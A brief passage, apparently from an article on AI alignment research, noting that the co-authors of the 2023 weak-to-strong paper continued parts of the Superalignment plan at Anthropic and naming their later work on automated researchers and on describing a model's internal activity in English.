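Leike, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeff Wu, who co-wrote the 2023 weak-to-strong paper, have continued parts of the Superalignment plan at Anthropic, which never promised to finish it by July 2027. Kirchner helped write the 2026 study of automated researchers, and Wu worked on the method for describing a model's internal activity in English.
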